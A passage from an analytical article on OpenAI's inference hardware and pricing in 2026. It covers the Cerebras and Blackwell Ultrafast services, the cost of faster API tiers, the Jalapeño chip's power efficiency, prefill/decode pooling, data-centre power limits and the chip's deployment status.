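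OpenAI had discussed faster inference with Cerebras and Groq. According to one of Reuters' sources, the talks with Groq ended when Nvidia signed a $20 billion licensing deal with it. Nvidia had also approached Cerebras about acquiring it, but Cerebras declined and announced a commercial deal with OpenAI in January 2026. On 30 January, Altman told reporters that customers using OpenAI's coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work", and that the Cerebras deal was one way to provide it. He added that speed matters less to casual ChatGPT users.

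The deal led first to Codex-Spark and then, on 13 August, to the Ultrafast service for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited Ultrafast to selected business customers (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). The company was short of capacity, and it told applicants on the sign-up page that it would choose among them by "workload fit and availability".

On 1 October, OpenAI launched an Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and generates tokens up to 8 times as fast as the Standard service. In a post on Nvidia's blog, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) quotes OpenAI's Uday Ruddarraju as saying that OpenAI used its internal models to optimize inference on these GPUs. So at least part of February's hardware problem was due to software. The post gives no speed in tokens per second, so it's unclear how close Blackwell came to the 750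 that Cerebras reached with Sol.

### The price of a shorter wait

OpenAI sells the same model at several speeds through its API. The prices below are for GPT-6.2 Astra in late November 2026 and come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The speed of Fast mode comes from OpenAI's *Fast mode*.

| Service | Price relative to Standard | Per million output tokens | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.5 | $20 | not for live use |
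| Background, 8-hour window | 0.6 | $24 | done within 8 hours |
| Background, 2-hour window | 0.7 | $28 | done within 2 hours |
| Standard | 1 | $40 | baseline |
| Fast | 2 | $80 | up to 2.5 times Standard |
| Ultrafast, to 28 February 2027 | 3 | $120 | up to 8 times Standard on GPT-6 Astra |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | 6 | $240 | same |

Suppose a question needs 20,000 output tokens and takes six minutes on Standard. If GPT-6.2 speeds up as much as the table's last column suggests, Fast takes 2.4 minutes and Ultrafast 45 seconds. The output costs $0.80 on Standard, $1.60 on Fast and $2.40 on Ultrafast.

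Moving from Standard to Fast therefore costs about 22 cents per minute saved. Moving from Fast to Ultrafast costs 48 cents per minute saved, or $29 an hour, and from March that rises to $1.94 per minute, or $116 an hour. The March price is hard to justify unless someone whose time is expensive is waiting or the delay itself does damage. OpenAI's examples for Ultrafast include diagnosing an outage in progress and answering a shopper before they abandon a purchase.

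Agents get a worse deal, because the higher rates apply to input as well as output. The median coding step in Zhu and colleagues' data, with about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and 214 of output, costs about 6.5 cents at Standard rates, and output accounts for only 13% of that. A hundred such steps cost $6.50 on Standard and $13 on Fast. At Codex's median speed of 61 tokens per second, generating the output takes 351 seconds in total, so making it 2.5 times as fast saves three and a half minutes. That works out to about $1.85 per minute, more than eight times what the reasoning question paid for the same upgrade. (A faster start to each answer would improve the bargain, but OpenAI quotes no figure for that.)

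Anthropic also has a fast mode for its Claude models. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports that Sol on Ultrafast ran 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in that mode, which implies about 150 tokens per second for Opus. Sol's own Fast mode works out to at most 134 tokens per second, since Standard is about 54, so the two companies' fast modes were probably close in August. However, Er works for Cerebras, and the comparison sets the top speed of Cerebras' own service against output speeds reported by Artificial Analysis.

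Customers who request Fast service don't always get it. Once a customer sends a million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. If traffic grows faster than that, OpenAI may process some requests at Standard speed and charge the Standard price. This makes sense because fast service needs small batches, so OpenAI can handle a sudden increase only if it has spare chips.

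### Ultrafast service at the efficiency of Fast

When OpenAI published Jalapeño's results, it said the chip would run ultra-fast service at efficiencies previously available only in fast mode, and fast service at efficiencies previously available only in batched mode. It said batched work would become more efficient too.

OpenAI didn't attach speeds to the three modes, but the DeepSeek R1 results allow a rough check of the second part. Take 167 to 169 tokens per second per user as "fast" and peak throughput as "batched":

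| System | At 167 to 169 tokens/s per user | At peak throughput |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, multi-token | about 3,400 tokens/s per kW | about 13,100 |
| Jalapeño, single-token | 12,258 | 19,641 |

On the GB300, a fast token uses almost four times as much power as a batched one, and OpenAI charges exactly four times as much for Fast as for Batch. The match is partly luck, since prices depend on demand and competition as well as cost, but it suggests that the premium has a physical basis.

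Jalapeño at the fast setting reaches 94% of the GB300's peak, so the claim nearly holds even against a GPU with speculative decoding. This result depends on the 3,400 figure, which comes from SemiAnalysis's cost figures rather than a direct measurement.

The claim about ultra-fast service is harder to test on R1, because OpenAI's summary figures include no throughput for speeds between 169 and 700 tokens per second per user. On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño processed roughly three times as many tokens per kilowatt at 535 tokens per second as the GB200 did at 330. This supports OpenAI's claim that Jalapeño is both faster and more efficient, although the GB200 results were already seven months old.

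"Previously" also refers to August. If OpenAI's models have since found better ways to run Blackwell, the GPU's fast and ultra-fast modes are now more efficient, and Jalapeño has to beat a stronger baseline than the one OpenAI measured.

### Spending the gain on speed, capacity or price

A better chip moves the whole Pareto frontier outward, and the operator then chooses where on the new frontier to work. For example, the hypothetical 10-kilowatt machine from the first section takes 10 milliseconds per pass to fetch the weights, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each user's cache. Suppose a new machine draws the same power but has a fixed time of 2.5 milliseconds per pass, plus 0.06 milliseconds per user. It is about four times as fast for a lone user and has 1.7 times the peak throughput, much like Jalapeño's single-token lead on R1.

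| Setting | Requests at once | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 50 | 67 | 3,333 |
| New machine, all for speed | about 10 | 320 | 3,333 |
| New machine, in between | 100 | 118 | 11,765 |
| New machine, all for capacity | about 208 | 67 | 13,900 |

In the second row, every user gets tokens 4.8 times as fast and total output stays the same, because the machine runs only ten requests at once but finishes each one much sooner. In the last row, users notice no difference in speed, and the operator serves about four times as many of them.

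The setting that increases capacity also allows lower prices. If the number of users stays the same, the operator needs only about a quarter as much power to serve them and can cut prices or keep the savings. The in-between setting gives each user 1.8 times the speed and still produces 3.5 times as many tokens. Raising the speed from 118 to 320 tokens per second per user cuts the operator's output by more than two-thirds.

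Altman's remark about casual users suggests that OpenAI might give the extra speed to Codex and paying developers, and the extra capacity to everyday ChatGPT. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a similar policy for hardware in general in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026). She writes that the company uses premium systems where capability matters most and favors efficiency where scale and cost matter more.

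She also expects efficiency gains to reach users. If OpenAI's prices followed its claim about Jalapeño, Ultrafast would fall from 6 times the Standard rate to 2 times, and Fast would fall from 2 times to half, but OpenAI has not promised these cuts. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) ("OpenAI in talks to deploy its Jalapeño AI chips") cites a person who said the company designed the chip to lower hardware costs and improve its margins. OpenAI wrote that the chip can let revenue grow faster than the cost of serving customers. Some of the saving comes from changing suppliers rather than from the chip itself, since OpenAI pays Broadcom's margins instead of Nvidia's, which Shan and colleagues describe as higher.

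Friar also expects cheaper AI to increase total use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. If she is right, new demand could soon fill any capacity that Jalapeño frees. OpenAI would then have to choose again between serving more people and serving them faster.

### One pool of chips or two

How much of this capacity OpenAI can use depends on how it divides work among its chips. Many Nvidia systems run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, each tuned for its phase, while Jalapeño runs both on one pool.

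For example, an operator with 100 chips might serve two kinds of request. Summarizing a long document takes 3 chip-seconds of prefill and 2 of decode, while a short question that needs a lot of reasoning takes 1 chip-second of prefill and 4 of decode. If the operator expects mostly summaries and assigns 60 chips to prefill and 40 to decode, each group can handle exactly 20 summaries per second.

In the evening, the traffic changes to reasoning questions, and the 40 decode chips can finish only 10 per second. Prefill for those questions takes 10 chips, so the other 50 prefill chips sit idle while users wait in a queue. A single pool would still handle 20 questions per second, because each needs 5 chip-seconds in total and any chip could do either prefill or decode.

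The example is unfair to separation so far, since it gives no reward for specializing. Suppose separate groups work 25% faster:

| Arrangement | Summaries per second | Reasoning questions per second |
|---|---|---|
| One pool | 20 | 20 |
| 60 prefill, 40 decode, 25% faster | 25 | 12.5 |

Separating the phases now completes more requests overall if summaries dominate more than 60% of the time, so an operator whose traffic hardly changes should separate them. Shan and colleagues accept this where demand is large, stable and predictable. They were surprised that OpenAI didn't do it, because Nvidia and AMD GPUs benefit significantly from separation even when both phases run on the same type of chip.

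If both groups use the same chip, the operator can also reassign chips during the day. With 20 on prefill and 80 on decode, the evening traffic would run at 25 questions per second. But the operator has to predict the change in traffic and keep spare chips in both groups in case the prediction is wrong. The transfer of KV caches between the groups can also fail.

In a service with over a billion weekly users, individual habits average out and the daily rhythm is predictable, which favors separating prefill from decode, but slower changes in demand are harder to foresee. Shan and colleagues point out that the balance between input, cached input and output shifted significantly as AI use moved from plain chat to reasoning and then to agents. A company that buys specialized prefill and decode chips fixes their ratio for as long as it keeps the hardware. Jalapeño chips are all the same, so OpenAI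 could presumably still separate the phases in software if its traffic settled down.

The single pool also suits OpenAI because it sells several speeds. It can run small batches for Fast customers during working hours and use the same chips for large overnight jobs. However, OpenAI has separate pools across its suppliers. If demand for Sol on Ultrafast fell, OpenAI would need to find other suitable work for the Cerebras systems that serve it.

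### Why OpenAI counts tokens per kilowatt

A company can order more chips within months, but a larger grid connection can take years. Shan and colleagues explain that a site's power limit also depends on its cooling and backup generators, so an operator can't simply add more racks.

A site limited to 100 megawatts could run 80,000 Jalapeño chips at 1,250 watts per chip, or about 47,000 GB300s at 2,120 watts per chip. When serving R1 at 167 to 169 tokens per second per request, each Jalapeño chip could handle between five and six requests at once, while each GB300 with multi-token prediction could handle about three.

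| Hardware | Chips in 100 MW | Requests served at once |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | 80,000 | about 450,000 |
| GB300 | 47,000 | about 150,000 |

The Jalapeño figure looks somewhat better than it should because its 1,250 watts exclude cooling and other power used outside the racks. Even so, a threefold difference would be equivalent to having another 200 megawatts of power.

OpenAI's recent plans show how hard the alternative is. The developer SB Energy plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease, according to SiliconANGLE. Politics may slow such projects further. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data-centre construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. Two days later, OpenAI repeated a promise to pay for the grid upgrades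 it needs and said it would cut its power use when demand on the grid is especially high (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*).

That last promise gives OpenAI another reason to sell slow service. When the grid is under strain, requests with an eight-hour window are the obvious ones to postpone, and the remaining power is more useful if each kilowatt produces more tokens for people who can't wait.

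Friar's essay describes getting more useful work from every unit of compute and sending demand to the hardware with the best performance per dollar. It doesn't name electricity as the limit. The best chip can depend on whether performance is measured per dollar or per megawatt. Jalapeño beats Vera Rubin per megawatt but roughly ties with it per dollar. If power is the tighter limit, as Shan and colleagues say, the per-megawatt comparison matters more. The borrowing costs now under discussion for a Jalapeño site suggest that money is limited too.

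### Why OpenAI still buys from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras

Jalapeño can't replace OpenAI's other hardware. OpenAI said in August that it would keep deploying chips from Nvidia and other partners widely, for both training and inference. Training alone would require those chips, and Jalapeño won't be available in large numbers for about a year.

Friar also gives commercial reasons. Different chips lead on different measures, and the lead keeps changing. She credits OpenAI's suppliers, including Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, with a range of strengths that includes low-latency inference. Keeping real alternatives also helps with what she calls "pricing discipline". A supplier has less room to raise prices if the customer can move work to a chip of its own, even if most of that work never moves.

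Nvidia can offer OpenAI financing that a less wealthy chip designer can't easily match. In September 2025, it said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, although Reuters reported that the talks were still dragging on in February. For the Ohio campus, Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* reports that Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI will lease 8 gigawatts there and use the site only for Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's support makes the campus easier to finance, and OpenAI must then use Nvidia's chips there however well Jalapeño performs.

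### Where Jalapeño stands in December 2026

In June, OpenAI planned an initial deployment by the end of 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of gigawatt-scale data centres with Microsoft and other partners "beginning in 2026". The start date hadn't changed by August, but the first racks will draw far less than a gigawatt.

According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI was working with neoclouds, companies that rent out AI hardware, and planned to gather reliability data with its data-centre partners through January 2027. Its next goal after the first production token was 100 megawatts. Shan and colleagues expected most of 2027's output near the end of the year, and Sina Finance's source also says that large shipments won't start until then.

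The chips that arrive then should be better than the ones OpenAI tested. If the revised B0's gain of roughly 25% in performance per watt held at that speed, the 450,000 requests in the 100-megawatt example would rise to about 560,000. OpenAI says a second generation of its own chip is "deep in development" and a third is taking shape, but it has given no dates.

The largest known plan for Jalapeño became public at the start of December. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that OpenAI is discussing installing about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, adds that the site is a 1.2-gigawatt campus near Austin, Texas, with two planned buildings of about 300 and 450 megawatts. OpenAI signed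 a 1.2-gigawatt lease with SB Energy in January, so this may be the same campus.

Three hundred megawatts can power at most 240,000 chips at 1,250 watts each. That would be a substantial deployment for a first chip, but 300 megawatts is less than 4% of the 8 gigawatts that OpenAI plans to fill with Nvidia hardware in Ohio.

The deal isn't done. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to Faisal. Sina Finance reports that SB Energy wants to borrow billions of dollars for the building and lenders are discussing an interest rate in the high teens, which reflects how risky they consider the project. A second source said the rate wasn't final. The same account says OpenAI is also discussing other Jalapeño projects.

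OpenAI doesn't seem to plan to share the chip soon. Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that the company said in September it would have its "hands full" with Jalapeño for "a good long time", though it left open a broader rollout later.

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that any ChatGPT or Codex traffic runs on Jalapeño. The closest is the laboratory demonstration of Codex-Spark. Where OpenAI or Nvidia has named the hardware behind an Ultrafast service, it is Cerebras or Blackwell. OpenAI still has a few weeks to meet its target, and it could already be running a small, unannounced trial. Customers would struggle to notice, because the label on each API response gives the speed tier, not the chip.
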